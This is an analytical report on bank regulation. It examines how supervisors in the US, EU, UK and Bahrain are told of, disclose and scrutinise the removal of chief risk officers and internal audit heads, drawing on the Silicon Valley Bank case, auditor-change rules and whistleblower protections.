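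The rules apply only to institutions that are short of capital or in "troubled condition", which roughly means having one of the two worst supervisory ratings or being under a formal enforcement order. The typical dangerous case, however, is a profitable, fast-growing bank that dismisses a CRO for objecting to the growth. That bank is neither short of capital nor officially troubled, so it can replace the CRO without notifying either agency. By the time the rules apply, the bank may already have suffered the losses the CRO warned about.

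Even at a troubled bank, the notice describes the person coming in. The agency will learn that the post was vacant and can ask why, but the bank does not have to volunteer the reason. While the post is empty, the bank has no appointment to report.

US supervisors have other ways to learn of a dismissal. Examiners at the largest banks work there more or less permanently and meet the CRO often, so they would probably hear of it within days. They can also read the minutes of the meeting at which the directors voted. An enforcement order can require a particular bank to notify its supervisor. But these all depend on how closely the agency watches the bank, and an examiner at a smaller bank may not learn of the change until the next inspection.

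American law is stricter in the derivatives markets. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) adopted rules for trading platforms for swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. The rules required a majority of the platform's board to approve the removal of its chief compliance officer, and the platform to report the removal within two business days. The CFTC loosened parts of its rules on these officers in 2021.

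Its rules for clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee payment, are closer to the bank case. A clearing house must report the departure of key personnel, defined to include the chief risk officer as well as the chief compliance officer, within two business days. It must identify whoever is filling in, but it does not have to explain why the officer left.

Some large US banks are also registered as swap dealers. If a swap dealer's chief compliance officer leaves, the firm has 30 days to notify the National Futures Association, the derivatives industry's self-regulatory body. The same bank does not have to notify the OCC if it removes its chief risk officer, whose responsibilities cover the entire loan book.

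### Bahrain proposes a veto

In February 2014 the Central Bank of Bahrain, which supervises the country's banks, asked them to comment on a proposed rule that would have required more than notice. A bank would have needed the central bank's written approval before dismissing or suspending anyone working in internal audit, risk management, compliance, anti-money-laundering or internal Shari'a review (which checks that an Islamic bank's business follows religious law). It could not have told the person until the approval arrived.

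The proposal would have let the supervisor object to such departures, which the banks already had to report. One bank pointed out in its comments that the existing rulebook required immediate notice when an approved person left a post for any reason, and advance written notice of changes to senior positions.

The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Prior Approval Required for Dismissal of Persons in Control Functions* (2014) contains the comments and the central bank's answers. Replying to one of the first comments, the central bank wrote that banks would still have to notify it of dismissals but would not need its prior approval. It referred the banks back to this reply in more than 40 of its 54 numbered answers. The veto did not become law, although the title and a summary that circulates with the document suggest otherwise.

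Many banks objected to the delay. They argued that if an auditor is suspected of fraud, the bank must be able to send the person home that day, because an employee who stays at work while officials consider the case can destroy evidence or do more damage. Standard Chartered warned that the rule could jeopardise internal investigations, because the bank could not follow its own procedures for suspending staff.

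The objection is strong against the text as drafted, which required approval for suspensions as well as dismissals, but much weaker against a veto limited to dismissals. Several respondents proposed such a veto. One bank accepted approval for dismissals provided that it could suspend people at once and inform the central bank afterwards. Another suggested that the bank should be free to withdraw all work from the employee while waiting for approval. One respondent wanted a ten-day limit, after which silence would count as consent.

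Labour law was a more awkward obstacle. Under Bahrain's private-sector labour law, either side could end an open-ended contract for monthly paid staff with thirty days' notice. Some banks doubted that a central bank rule could override a right that came from a decree with the force of law. Another respondent noted that an employer had to start investigating misconduct within seven days of discovering it, and that penalties had time limits too. A bank that waited for permission might lose the right to punish an employee who had broken the rules. A legislature could solve this problem by changing the law, which a central bank cannot do alone.

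The most serious objections concerned the position of an officer the bank had tried and failed to dismiss. One bank wrote that such a person would be "more like an employee of the CBB being paid by the bank". Another supported independence from the business lines and from management, but not a new "independence from the Bank".

Their worry is reasonable. If the central bank refused a removal, the CRO would go back to working for a chief executive and a board who had both wanted the CRO to leave. They could exclude the CRO from meetings and ignore the reports, and the central bank could hardly police every instance of this. The central bank would also have vouched for the CRO, so if the CRO later missed a large loss, the bank's directors could say that they had wanted somebody else.

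Standard Chartered asked whether the central bank would assess the grounds for each dismissal for poor performance, and how. To decide whether a risk manager is weak or merely unpopular, officials would have to study the person's work and the bank's appraisals, and hear both sides. The proposal covered all control-function employees, including the most junior, so officials might have had to do this many times a year. With little time and partial information, they would probably approve most requests. A chief executive could then cite the approval to defend a dismissal, just as they could cite a compliant board's vote.

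Several other respondents accepted that the central bank should approve appointments to these posts but insisted that dismissal was a matter for the directors and shareholders. One feared friction between management and the board, and another thought the rule would harm Bahrain as a banking centre. JP Morgan pointed out that dismissed employees could already go to the labour courts. Compensating the employee does little for depositors, however, if the bank has lost a useful critic.

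A few respondents supported the proposal. One agreed that the independence of people in control functions required prior approval. Another wanted the rule to cover removal from the post by any means, and perhaps other positions as well. A third suggested including the financial controller and the secretary to the board. These comments were short, and none answered the point about an officer whom the bank no longer wanted.

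In the most useful comment, one respondent wrote that the rule might protect people in control functions, but that a bank could pressure an unwanted employee into resigning, which is not technically a dismissal. This problem is especially likely with a veto, because a bank that might be refused permission has a strong reason to obtain a resignation instead. If the bank only has to report a dismissal, it can tolerate the embarrassment.

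The supporters' better argument, which they barely made, is that only a decision before the dismissal can keep a critic in post. A supervisor that learns of a wrongful dismissal afterwards can punish the bank, but by then the CRO has left and the staff have drawn conclusions from the dismissal. This argument is strongest for a handful of senior posts, where the officials would have few cases and would already know the people involved. One respondent proposed a list of such posts, made up of the heads of the control functions and the officers responsible for reporting money laundering, but the central bank did not pursue it.

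Vetoes of this kind exist elsewhere in banking. In India, a bank needs the Reserve Bank of India's prior approval to end its chief executive's appointment. Because statute requires this approval, the rule avoids the conflict with labour law that the Bahraini banks complained of.

### What Bahrain adopted instead

The final rule of April 2014 is in the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook, under *Other Notifications* (2011). A bank must notify the central bank in writing, with the reason, when it dismisses or suspends any member of staff in the same five functions. The central bank kept the wide coverage, so the rule applies to a junior risk analyst as well as the CRO.

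The rule sets no deadline and does not require banks to give notice before the removal. By contrast, the preceding item in the rulebook requires banks to report proposed changes of ownership "prior to the change taking place".

In its replies, the central bank also said it had amended the wording to cover all staff changes, including resignations, but the rule on the five functions mentions only dismissal and suspension. Resignations by senior officers came under the separate duty to report when an approved person left a post. For more junior staff, the route the respondent had warned about seems to have stayed open.

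The central bank's powers to act afterwards partly make up for the advance control it gave up. If a notice gives it cause for concern, it may investigate. If it finds "any irregularity, misconduct or unfair decisions", it may take enforcement action against the bank, which can include action on the "fit and proper" status of the people responsible. A manager needs that status to hold a senior post in a Bahraini bank, so a chief executive who unfairly dismissed a CRO could in principle become ineligible for his or her own post.

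The adopted version resembles one bank's proposal in the consultation, which was to report dismissals within 24 hours and accept remedial action if the central bank found that a dismissal had compromised the function's independence. It is tougher on individuals than that proposal. It may also be a stronger deterrent than a veto, because a chief executive who asks for permission and is refused faces no further consequence. But it depends on the central bank's willingness to overrule a board's judgement after the event, and it is unclear whether the central bank has ever used the power against a chief executive.

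The Central Bank of Bahrain (2018) later required banks to discuss with it the reasons for removing a chief risk officer. *Part One* (2023), its present governance rules, keeps that duty and extends it to the heads of internal audit and compliance. A board committee recommends each of these removals, and neither the chief executive nor any other senior manager may sit on that committee.

In 2025 the Central Bank of Bahrain reduced the number of senior positions that need its consent and left more of the responsibility for personnel decisions with boards and chief executives, according to Zawya's *Bahrain's CBB introduces regulations for licensed financial institutions*. Under the central bank's *Notification Requirements* (2025), a firm has five working days to report that a senior manager has resigned, been suspended or dismissed, faced disciplinary action or moved to another job in the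 group. The period starts when the firm accepts the resignation or makes the decision.

This is the only Bahraini rule that both covers a wide range of events and sets a firm deadline, but it does not require the bank to give reasons. If a CRO resigns under pressure, the bank must therefore notify the central bank within a week, but the central bank will have to ask why the CRO left. If the bank dismisses the CRO, it must also give a written reason and discuss it.

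| Rule | Officers covered | Event | Deadline | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, governance chapter | CRO | Removal | None | Reasons, in a discussion |
| Basel, internal audit chapter | Head of internal audit | Any departure | Prompt, by implication | Circumstances |
| Basel, compliance chapter | Head of compliance | Any departure | None | Reasons |
| EBA guidelines | Heads of control functions at significant institutions | Removal approved by the board | Promptly | Main reasons |
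| UK, Form C | Senior managers | Any departure | Seven business days, with an earlier alert for dismissals | Reason |
| OCC and Federal Reserve | Successors at troubled or undercapitalised institutions | Appointment | Before the appointment | None for the removal |
| CFTC, clearing houses | Key personnel, including the CRO | Any departure | Two business days | None |
| Bahrain, 2014 rule | All staff in control functions | Dismissal or suspension | None | Reason |
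| Bahrain, 2025 rule | Directors and senior managers | Resignation, dismissal, suspension, discipline or transfer | Five working days | None |

### Control through the successor in the EU

EU banking law gives supervisors no express power to forbid the removal of a CRO, but it does give them a say over the successor. Under Article 91a of the Capital Requirements Directive, the heads of control functions and the finance director at large banks must pass fitness assessments by both the bank and the supervisor. The EBF, which represents Europe's banks, has stressed that this double assessment applies only to those posts, not to other holders of key functions.

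According to the law firm PwC Legal, some of these officers may not have faced equivalent scrutiny before, and the supervisor should finish its assessment within four months but may take two more if it has concerns. A chief executive who removes a CRO in January might therefore wait until May or July for a decision on the replacement. Meanwhile, officials can ask the bank why the post is vacant and ask the candidate what they have heard about the predecessor's departure.

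A bank that expects these questions has a reason to prepare good answers before it removes anyone. The expected delay also makes it more disruptive to remove someone in anger, particularly if there is no obvious successor. It is less disruptive where national law lets the new officer start work before the supervisor has decided.

This control is only indirect, however. The assessment concerns only the candidate, so a supervisor would have a weak legal basis for rejecting a suitable one to punish the bank for dismissing the previous CRO. It also could not reinstate that CRO. Supervisors can require a bank to remove an unfit officer, but their formal powers over these posts do not help them prevent a removal.

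The assessment also does not test whether the new CRO will contradict the chief executive, so a chief executive who wants a less outspoken CRO can choose one with an excellent record. Officials can check a candidate's qualifications and look for past misconduct, but it is difficult to tell from an interview whether the candidate is willing to deliver bad news.

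## Public disclosure of a removal

When a bank explains a CRO's removal to its supervisor in confidence, only the supervisor can act on the information. Public disclosure lets people with their own money or careers at stake act on it too. Shareholders can question the board at the annual meeting. Companies with uninsured deposits can ask what happened before deciding whether to keep their money in the bank. Candidates for the vacant post can call the former CRO for another account of the removal. Disclosure also puts some pressure on the supervisor, because reporters may ask how it responded to the removal.

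The Basel Committee says only that a bank "should" disclose a CRO's removal. In July 2018 the Central Bank of Bahrain made disclosure compulsory with rule HC-6.6.13, which follows the Basel paragraph almost sentence by sentence. The rule said that if a bank removed its CRO "for any reason", "this must be disclosed publicly". But it set no deadline and did not require the bank to publish its reasons, so a sentence in the next annual report might have satisfied it.

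In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's online register lists the people who hold senior management functions at each bank, so anyone who checks it can see that a CRO has left the post, but not why.

### Which departures US listed banks must report

The United States has no general rule requiring a bank to announce the removal of its CRO. Companies listed there must report certain events to the SEC on Form 8-K, a short public filing, and Item 5.02 of the form covers departures. Foreign banks with a US listing are mostly exempt from Form 8-K.

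Item 5.02 lists five posts: the principal executive officer, the president, and the principal financial, accounting and operating officers. The CRO is not among them. The item also covers "named executive officers", the people whose pay the company must publish each year, usually in its proxy statement to shareholders. The SEC added this group in 2006 (Posner, *Reminder*).

The current definition covers the chief executive, the finance director and the three other best-paid executive officers at the end of the year. It can also include up to two people who would have been among those three if they had not left. A CRO who does not hold one of the five listed posts is therefore covered only if paid enough. If a bank's heads of lending, trading and wealth management all earn more than its CRO, the bank can replace the CRO without filing anything. If the head of trading has a bad year and earns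 less than the CRO, the CRO goes into the next proxy statement, and the bank would then have to report the CRO's departure, even though the CRO's job has not changed.

The rule can also miss a recently hired CRO. SEC staff guidance defines a named executive officer as someone whose pay the company had to disclose in its most recent filing that required executive pay disclosure. A CRO who joined in January 2025 on a very large salary would normally first appear in the spring 2026 proxy statement. If the bank dismissed that CRO in December 2025, it would not have to file a report.

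The staff interpret "termination" broadly for covered officers. In one of their examples, a company must report a termination when it takes away all of its principal operating officer's duties, even if the officer keeps the title and stays on the payroll. If the staff treated a CRO on the pay list the same way, a bank could not avoid a report by leaving the CRO with a title but no duties. However, a company has to report only a decision to resign, not talks about a possible resignation, so a bank can negotiate an exit in private for months.

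The company has four business days to file the report. For an officer's departure, it has to disclose only that the officer is leaving and when. Some companies add an explanation, but the amount of information "varies greatly", according to *CEO and CFO Departures*, Audit Analytics' review of departures between 2016 and 2018.

If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director has written about it. It must also let the director respond publicly to its description. These requirements do not apply to a CRO who resigns over the same disagreement but does not sit on the board.

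The SEC may soon narrow the rule. Its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on 13 November 2026, would limit the named executive officers to the chief executive and finance director. Both already hold posts on the Item 5.02 list, so the change would largely restore the position before 2006, and no CRO would be covered on the basis of pay. A bank could still publish its CRO's pay voluntarily, but this would not bring the CRO back under Form 8-K, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). The SEC aims to simplify pay reporting, and the loss of some departure reports would be a side effect. The existing rules remain in force while the SEC takes comments.

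### Ten months without an announcement at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no CRO for almost eight months of 2022. Supervisors knew about the vacancy, but the public did not learn its dates until a week before the failure.

The bank's parent, SVB Financial Group, had grown from about $50 billion in assets to more than $200 billion in a few years. In April 2023 the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of the failure, including supervisory records that it would normally keep secret. One chapter, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, gives the fullest account of the CRO's departure. Early in 2022 examiners found fundamental weaknesses in the group's board oversight, risk management and internal audit. The examiners and the company both concluded that the CRO, Laura Izurieta, lacked the experience for an institution of that size. In February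 the chief executive, Greg Becker, indicated that he intended to replace her.

The company opened talks with Izurieta and agreed on a separation "without cause". She stopped being CRO on 29 April 2022, as SVB Financial Group (2023) eventually disclosed in its proxy statement. She stayed until 1 October in a non-executive job to help with the transition. Her successor, Kim Olson, started on 27 December, almost eight months after the post became vacant.

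In the meantime a committee of senior risk officers ran the function. Many of them were new, and in August supervisors wrote that they were "still completing baseline assessments". Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation of Regulation YY, but after consulting Federal Reserve Board staff they decided not to, because the company was actively looking for someone suitable.

| Date | Event | When the public could learn of it |
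|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Chief executive indicates that he will replace the CRO | April 2023 |
| 29 April 2022 | CRO leaves the post | 3 March 2023 |
| 31 May 2022 | Supervisors demand urgent action on the board, risk management and internal audit | April 2023 |
| 17 August 2022 | Supervisors lower the ratings for governance and management | April 2023 |
| 1 October 2022 | Former CRO leaves the company | 3 March 2023 |
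| 27 December 2022 | New CRO starts | Appointment announced on 4 January 2023 |
| 10 March 2023 | Authorities close the bank | Same day |

Investors looking for clues in 2022 could have been misled. The corporate governance newsletter Non-GAAP pointed out that on 5 May, six days after Izurieta left the post, a public report of her share dealings still gave her title as chief risk officer. SVB (2023) praised Olson's experience when it announced her appointment in January, but did not mention her predecessor or a vacancy. The company gave the dates in the proxy statement it filed on 3 March, but did not explain why Izurieta had left. Fortune (2023) reported the gap on 10 March, the day the authorities closed the bank.

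On the SEC staff's reading of Item 5.02, SVB Financial Group appears to have had no duty to report Izurieta's departure as CRO. The relevant list of named executive officers was probably the most recent one when she departed, in the company's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022), dated 4 March 2022. It named seven executives, including the chief credit officer and the general counsel, but not the CRO. Non-GAAP argued that the company should have filed a Form 8-K in 2022 because the 2023 proxy statement listed Izurieta as a named executive officer, but that statement came out after she had left the post.

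The other US protections did not help much either. Silicon Valley Bank had a California charter, so the OCC's rule on board approval did not apply, and Regulation YY does not cover removals. Supervisors learned of the plan because they were already examining the company's governance.

The supervisors shared the company's doubts about Izurieta, so this was not a case of a bank silencing a critic. A rule that made her harder to remove might have kept her in a job for which both thought her unsuited. There is also no good reason to think that an announcement would have saved the bank. Its published accounts already showed large unrealised losses on its bonds, and investors who overlooked those losses might also have overlooked a vacancy. The bank had bought many of the bonds in 2021, when it still had a CRO.

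A long search for a CRO is not unusual. Clifford Rossi, a former risk officer at Citigroup, said in ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) that his own post there had been empty for eight months before he took it in 2007. But he thought the vacancy at SVB might have given people who wanted riskier investments more influence with the board's risk committee. That committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. Rossi took this as a sign of panic, though the supervisors' demands could also explain it.

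An announcement in May 2022 would still have let shareholders and large depositors ask who was checking the bank's risks while interest rates rose. Without one, only the supervisors could press the company about the vacancy, and they chose to wait. In September 2026, Bowman's *Initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2026) reported the first results of another review, in which consultants reassessed three earlier government reports. According to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), the consultants found that Federal Reserve staff knew, or should have known, about the bank's main vulnerabilities.

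### Departing auditors can contradict the company

When a US listed company changes its external auditor, the outside firm that checks its accounts, it must disclose much more than when it changes its CRO. Under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the change. It must also disclose any serious disagreement with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during the past two financial years and the period since, even if the disagreement was later settled.

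The company then has to show the auditor what it has written and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees and, if not, where it disagrees. The company has to ask early enough to publish the letter within ten business days of its own report. A company that falsely claims there was no disagreement therefore risks being publicly contradicted by the auditor.

US companies do not generally have to give their reasons for changing auditors, but they sometimes have to disclose a fact that explains the change. For instance, if an auditor leaves because the US audit regulator has revoked its registration, the SEC's staff expect the company to disclose the revocation.

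In Britain, section 519 of the Companies Act 2006 requires an auditor who leaves a listed company or a bank to send the company a statement explaining why. The company has 14 days to circulate the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to block it. Unless the court does so, the auditor also sends a copy to the public register of companies. An auditor who fails to provide the statement commits an offence, so the auditor and the company cannot lawfully agree to withhold it.

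Some evidence suggests that investors use this information. *A Market Test of Investor Reaction to Disagreements* (1982), by David Smith and Donald Nichols, found that share prices reacted worse when a company reported a disagreement with its departing auditor than when it changed auditors without one. *Market Reactions to Disclosure of Reportable Events* (2003), by Scott Whisenant, Srinivasan Sankaraguruswamy and K. Raghunandan, examined the other problems that companies must report when they change auditors. It found that investors reacted badly to doubts about the reliability of the accounts, but not noticeably to weaknesses in internal controls. The result for internal controls is discouraging for disclosures about CROs, because a dispute over risk management is more like a control weakness than an error in the accounts.

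In *Market Response to Earnings Surprises Conditional on Reasons for an Auditor Change* (2002), Karl Hackenbrack and Chris Hogan examined the reasons companies gave for changing auditors. Share prices moved less in response to unexpected profits or losses after changes attributed to disagreements or fees, and more after changes attributed to the quality of the auditor's service. Investors thus seem to have used the stated reason to decide how far to trust later earnings. None of the three studies covered risk officers, and companies that quarrel with their auditors often have other problems that also affect their share prices.

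A CRO would probably use a right of reply less freely than an auditor does. An audit firm has many clients, and its reputation suffers if it keeps quiet about bad accounts. A CRO has one employer, may be negotiating severance pay and needs to find a job at another bank, so a voluntary letter would often contain nothing useful. A duty to write one, on the British model, would give the CRO grounds to refuse a bank's offer of money for silence, but it would also force some officers into a public fight they would rather avoid.

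### Stock phrases, lawsuits and alarm

Even a brief announcement that a CRO has been removed gives investors the date, which they lacked at Silicon Valley Bank. It also lets them see whether the bank has a successor ready and how often it changes its CRO. But the bank can write that the CRO is leaving "to pursue other opportunities", the kind of phrase lawyers draft to reveal as little as possible, and a rule that demanded reasons might only produce longer phrases. A rule modelled on the auditor rules could reveal more by requiring the bank to answer a specific question, such as whether the CRO and the chief executive had disagreed about a major risk in the past two years. A false "no" is riskier for the bank than a vague phrase, since a listed company that knowingly misleads investors can face legal action.

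Banks also worry about defamation. If a bank announces that it dismissed its CRO for poor judgement, the CRO may sue, and even a bank that can prove its case will spend time and money doing so. This is a good argument against making banks publish detailed criticism, but a weak one against making them announce a removal and its date.

The law can also reduce the risk. US securities firms must file a form explaining why a broker left, and New York's highest court held in *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007) that a broker cannot sue for defamation over what the firm writes on it. This protects dishonest employers as well as honest ones, so a similar rule for banks would make the CRO's right of reply more important. British law protects the company by letting a court block an auditor's statement if the auditor is using it to publicise defamatory material.

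Bank secrecy is a harder problem because US banks generally may not publish what examiners tell them in confidence. SVB Financial Group could have announced that it was replacing its CRO, but could not lawfully have added that its supervisors thought she lacked the right experience. A rule requiring US banks to give their full reasons would need an exception for such cases, and the public might then learn the least about the removals that most worried supervisors.

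The most serious objection to disclosure is that depositors may panic. Depositors tried to take $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and a bank already under suspicion has reason to fear any bad news about its risk management. But listed US banks must already report a finance director's departure within four business days. That news should worry depositors at least as much, and banks routinely survive it. Secrecy is also risky because the news may come out later, at a worse time. SVB Financial Group disclosed that its chief risk officer post was vacant five days before it announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds, though there is no evidence that the vacancy contributed to the run.

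A rule could make an exception for the rare case in which an announcement would be dangerous. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation lets a bank delay releasing price-sensitive information if publication would threaten financial stability, the delay is in the public interest and the bank can keep the information confidential. The bank needs the consent of the relevant authority and must publish at once if the authority refuses.

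## Private access to the supervisor, before and after leaving

When a bank announces a removal or reports it to the supervisor, it gives its own account. To hear the officer's account, the supervisor has to talk to the officer, preferably without the chief executive present. They can talk at regular meetings while the officer is in post, at an interview when the officer leaves, or later, unless the officer has accepted money to keep quiet.

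### Meetings without management in the room

The Basel Committee's most detailed advice on these meetings is in its chapter on internal audit, which says supervisors should meet a bank's internal auditors periodically to discuss their view of the bank's risks, their findings and their plans. Under paragraph 10.73, the supervisor decides case by case whether senior managers attend. Neither the managers nor the head of internal audit can therefore insist on a particular arrangement, including a private meeting.

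The supervisor should meet the head of internal audit often enough to check that the bank is acting on earlier recommendations. The meetings can cover fraud, outsourcing, the valuation of hard-to-price assets and how the bank makes strategic decisions. The supervisor may also ask for internal audit reports and compare them with what the head of audit says in private. The supervisor can ask who edited the reports if the head of audit raises much more serious concerns than they contain.

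If the supervisor excludes managers from its meetings with the head of audit only when it is worried, the chief executive can tell from the exclusion that something is wrong and that the head of audit may have raised it. A supervisor can avoid this by reserving part of every meeting for a private conversation, even when there is nothing particular to discuss.

The Basel text is less specific about CROs. In its governance chapter, the Basel Committee asks supervisors to have regular contact with the people responsible for risk management, compliance and internal audit, through scheduled meetings and informal calls and e-mails, with more frequent contact at systemically important banks. The suggested subjects include pay, succession planning and "management issues", so a CRO could tell the supervisor about a dispute with the chief executive. But the chapter does not specify who else may attend,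 and a supervisor who only ever met the CRO alongside the chief executive would still be following it. In the same chapter, the Committee expects banks to let employees take serious concerns to the supervisor in confidence, so a CRO can at least ask for a private meeting.

US and EU banking rules let supervisors question a CRO, but they do not appear to give the CRO a right to a private meeting with the supervisor. Examiners of US national banks can question the banks' officers under oath. The European Central Bank can demand explanations from a bank's staff and can interview anyone else who consents, which would include a former CRO. EU law now guarantees heads of control functions direct access to the board rather than to the supervisor.

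The Federal Reserve's 2013 *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement* covers institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. It says the audit committee should meet the head of internal audit without senior managers when needed, but has no similar provision for private meetings between the head of internal audit and examiners. Examiners tell the head of internal audit whether they consider the function effective. If they consider it effective, they may rely on its work and reduce their own testing, though relying on it requires a good deal of contact in practice. The statement does not cover examiners' access to CROs.

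### How often auditors are told to change their findings

Surveys suggest that many internal auditors would have something to tell a supervisor in private. In early 2015 the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main international body, surveyed 14,518 practitioners in 166 countries. About 10,000 of them answered a question about whether anyone had ever directed them to "suppress or significantly modify a valid internal audit finding or report". Rittenberg reported in *Ethics and Pressure* that 23 percent said yes and 11 percent preferred not to answer. Among heads of internal audit, the figures were 29 percent and 5 percent respectively.

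Rittenberg and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, found a much higher rate in a separate survey of heads of internal audit in North America. Nearly 55 percent had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*. The Journal of Accountancy put the sample at 494 and reported that 49 percent had been told not to audit high-risk areas.

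Location does not seem to explain the large gap between 29 and 55 percent, since only about a quarter of the North Americans in the global survey reported pressure, although that group included junior staff. The survey about political pressure may have attracted people who had experienced it. It also covered any instruction to modify a finding, while the global survey counted only instructions to "significantly modify" a "valid" one. Both figures describe whole careers, so they do not show how many auditors face such pressure in a given year. Some instructions will have come from managers who thought the auditor was wrong. Both surveys covered internal auditors in all industries, and neither included CROs.

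The global survey also asked heads of audit who had experienced pressure where it came from, and they could name more than one source. Thirty-eight percent named the chief executive, 25 percent operations managers, 24 percent the finance director, 12 percent the board and 6 percent the audit committee. A rule that the board must approve a removal does little to protect an auditor whose board wants the finding changed, and the supervisor may be the only authority left to approach.

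Rittenberg also reported what happened to auditors, or members of their teams, who resisted pressure. A third of respondents mentioned being excluded from meetings, and 18 percent mentioned losing opportunities. Only 4 percent mentioned budget cuts, 1 percent demotion and 1 percent a pay cut. Most of these reprisals are much less severe than removal, so the bank would not have to put them to a board vote or report them to anyone.

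An outsider would also struggle to tell when a cut to audit staff is retaliation. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*, 18 percent of 373 internal auditors in North America said their department had lost staff in 2025, up from 11 percent the year before. Most of those cuts were probably made to save money. A head of audit who meets the supervisor regularly can point out that a particular cut came a month after a critical report.

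### Whether managers stop confiding

Private meetings with the supervisor could make an officer less useful inside the bank. A CRO learns a lot informally, for instance when a trader admits that a pricing model is wrong. If the trader expects the CRO to repeat this to the supervisor, he may tell a lawyer instead, or nobody. The chief executive may also start holding important discussions without the CRO.

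Senior managers sometimes avoid an officer for reasons like this. In slides about her research, Miller described a chief executive who, on a lawyer's advice, refused to meet the head of internal audit to avoid direct knowledge of a problem. A lawyer would have even more reason to give that advice if the head of audit were due to meet the supervisor soon.

The Basel Committee asks supervisors and internal auditors to ensure that closer communication does not undermine the independence of either, in fact or in appearance. An auditor could come to act as the supervisor's inspector and put the supervisor's priorities ahead of the board's when choosing audits. A supervisor who relies heavily on the auditor's work may hesitate to criticise it, because doing so would raise questions about the supervisor's own checks.

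The Committee's remedy is to make the relationship formal and visible. The supervisor normally initiates it, both sides conduct it in a "structured and transparent way", and the supervisor stays free to challenge the auditors' work even if it thinks highly of them. The bank's managers then know that the meetings happen and roughly what they cover, but not what the officer said. A routine private meeting is also less likely to look disloyal than one the officer had to request.

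Banks already have to open their records to supervisors, so a manager who tells the CRO about a faulty model cannot legitimately expect the supervisor never to learn of it. This weakens the objection that managers will confide less in a CRO who can speak privately to the supervisor. Auditors also reported being excluded from meetings simply for refusing to back down inside the company, so giving up contact with the supervisor would not guarantee that they were included.

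Managers may withhold information from officers who meet privately with supervisors. This is probably a bigger problem for CROs than for auditors, because a CRO needs to hear about a risky deal before anyone signs it, while an auditor mostly examines decisions afterwards and can demand the documents. There is little direct evidence on how much managers withhold. A CRO can reduce the problem by telling the chief executive about any serious concern before raising it with the supervisor, although that also gives the chief executive time to prepare a reply.

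### Exit interviews

Departing officers have less reason to protect the chief executive, and they know the recent disputes better than almost anyone. The Basel Committee suggests only that a supervisor consider meeting a former head of internal audit to discuss why he or she left. The Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB) turned this suggestion into a commitment in April 2018. Under rule HC-6.5.44, in *Permanency of the Internal Audit Function* (2018), when a head of internal audit leaves the role, the CBB "will meet with him/her to discuss the reasons".

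A supervisor that decides case by case whether to interview a departing officer has to rely mainly on the bank's notice of the departure. A bank with something to hide will cite personal reasons, and the supervisor may see no need to ask further. If every departing officer gets an interview, the bank cannot influence whether one takes place. The officer can also attend without seeming to have complained, which matters to someone who needs a reference.

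The Bahraini rule binds only the central bank, so the officer can decline to attend, or can attend and repeat their employer's official explanation. The rule sets no deadline and does not cover CROs. It is unclear whether it is still in force. The central bank rewrote its governance rules in 2023, but its online rulebook still displayed the rule, *HC-6.5.44* (2018), in March 2026.

An exit interview works best when it is held early. In another case that Miller described, an executive gave the chief executive and the board his or her version of events before the head of audit could present the audit results, and this swayed the conclusion. A supervisor can be swayed in the same way if it hears the bank's explanation first and meets the officer a month later. Under the Basel governance chapter, a bank that removes its head of internal audit should discuss the reasons with the supervisor, so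 the supervisor will often have two accounts to compare.

Officials should check the officer's account, because someone who has just lost a job has good reason to blame the chief executive and may sincerely misremember the dispute. Specific questions help, because officials can compare the answers with board papers and e-mails. They could ask which risks the officer and the chief executive had disagreed about in the past year, whether anyone had taken a warning out of a report to the board, and who first suggested that the officer should leave. They should also ask whether the officer has signed a settlement, since its terms may explain why the officer says very little.

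### Settlements and confidentiality agreements

Departing executives often accept severance pay in return for promising not to reveal confidential information or criticise the company. Banks have good reasons to protect customer data and business plans this way. But a broadly worded promise can also seem to cover conversations with the supervisor, and an officer who could lose a year's pay may not want to risk having them.

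The most direct US ban on using agreements to stop people from contacting a regulator is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", with an exception for certain communications between lawyers and clients. If an officer approaches the SEC, its staff may also speak to the officer directly without asking the company's lawyers.

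According to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a page by the whistleblower's law firm, KKC, the SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015 against the engineering company KBR, which paid a $130,000 penalty. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without its legal department's permission. The SEC acted even though it knew of no one the statement had silenced. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17*, a review of the settled cases, describes how the SEC has since also pursued companies over the wording of their separation agreements.

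Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It does not protect a former CRO who wants to tell the OCC that a bank is lending recklessly. To be protected, the CRO would have to go to the SEC with evidence that, for example, the bank had misled investors about those loans.

A separate US statute, *Depository institution employee protection remedy* (12 U.S.C. § 1831j), bars an insured bank from dismissing or otherwise penalising an employee for giving information to a federal banking agency or the Attorney General. The information can concern a possible violation of law, "gross mismanagement" or an abuse of authority. Congress added the last two grounds in 1993, and they help a CRO who complains about business that is legal but reckless. An ordinary disagreement over how fast to grow would probably not qualify as gross mismanagement.

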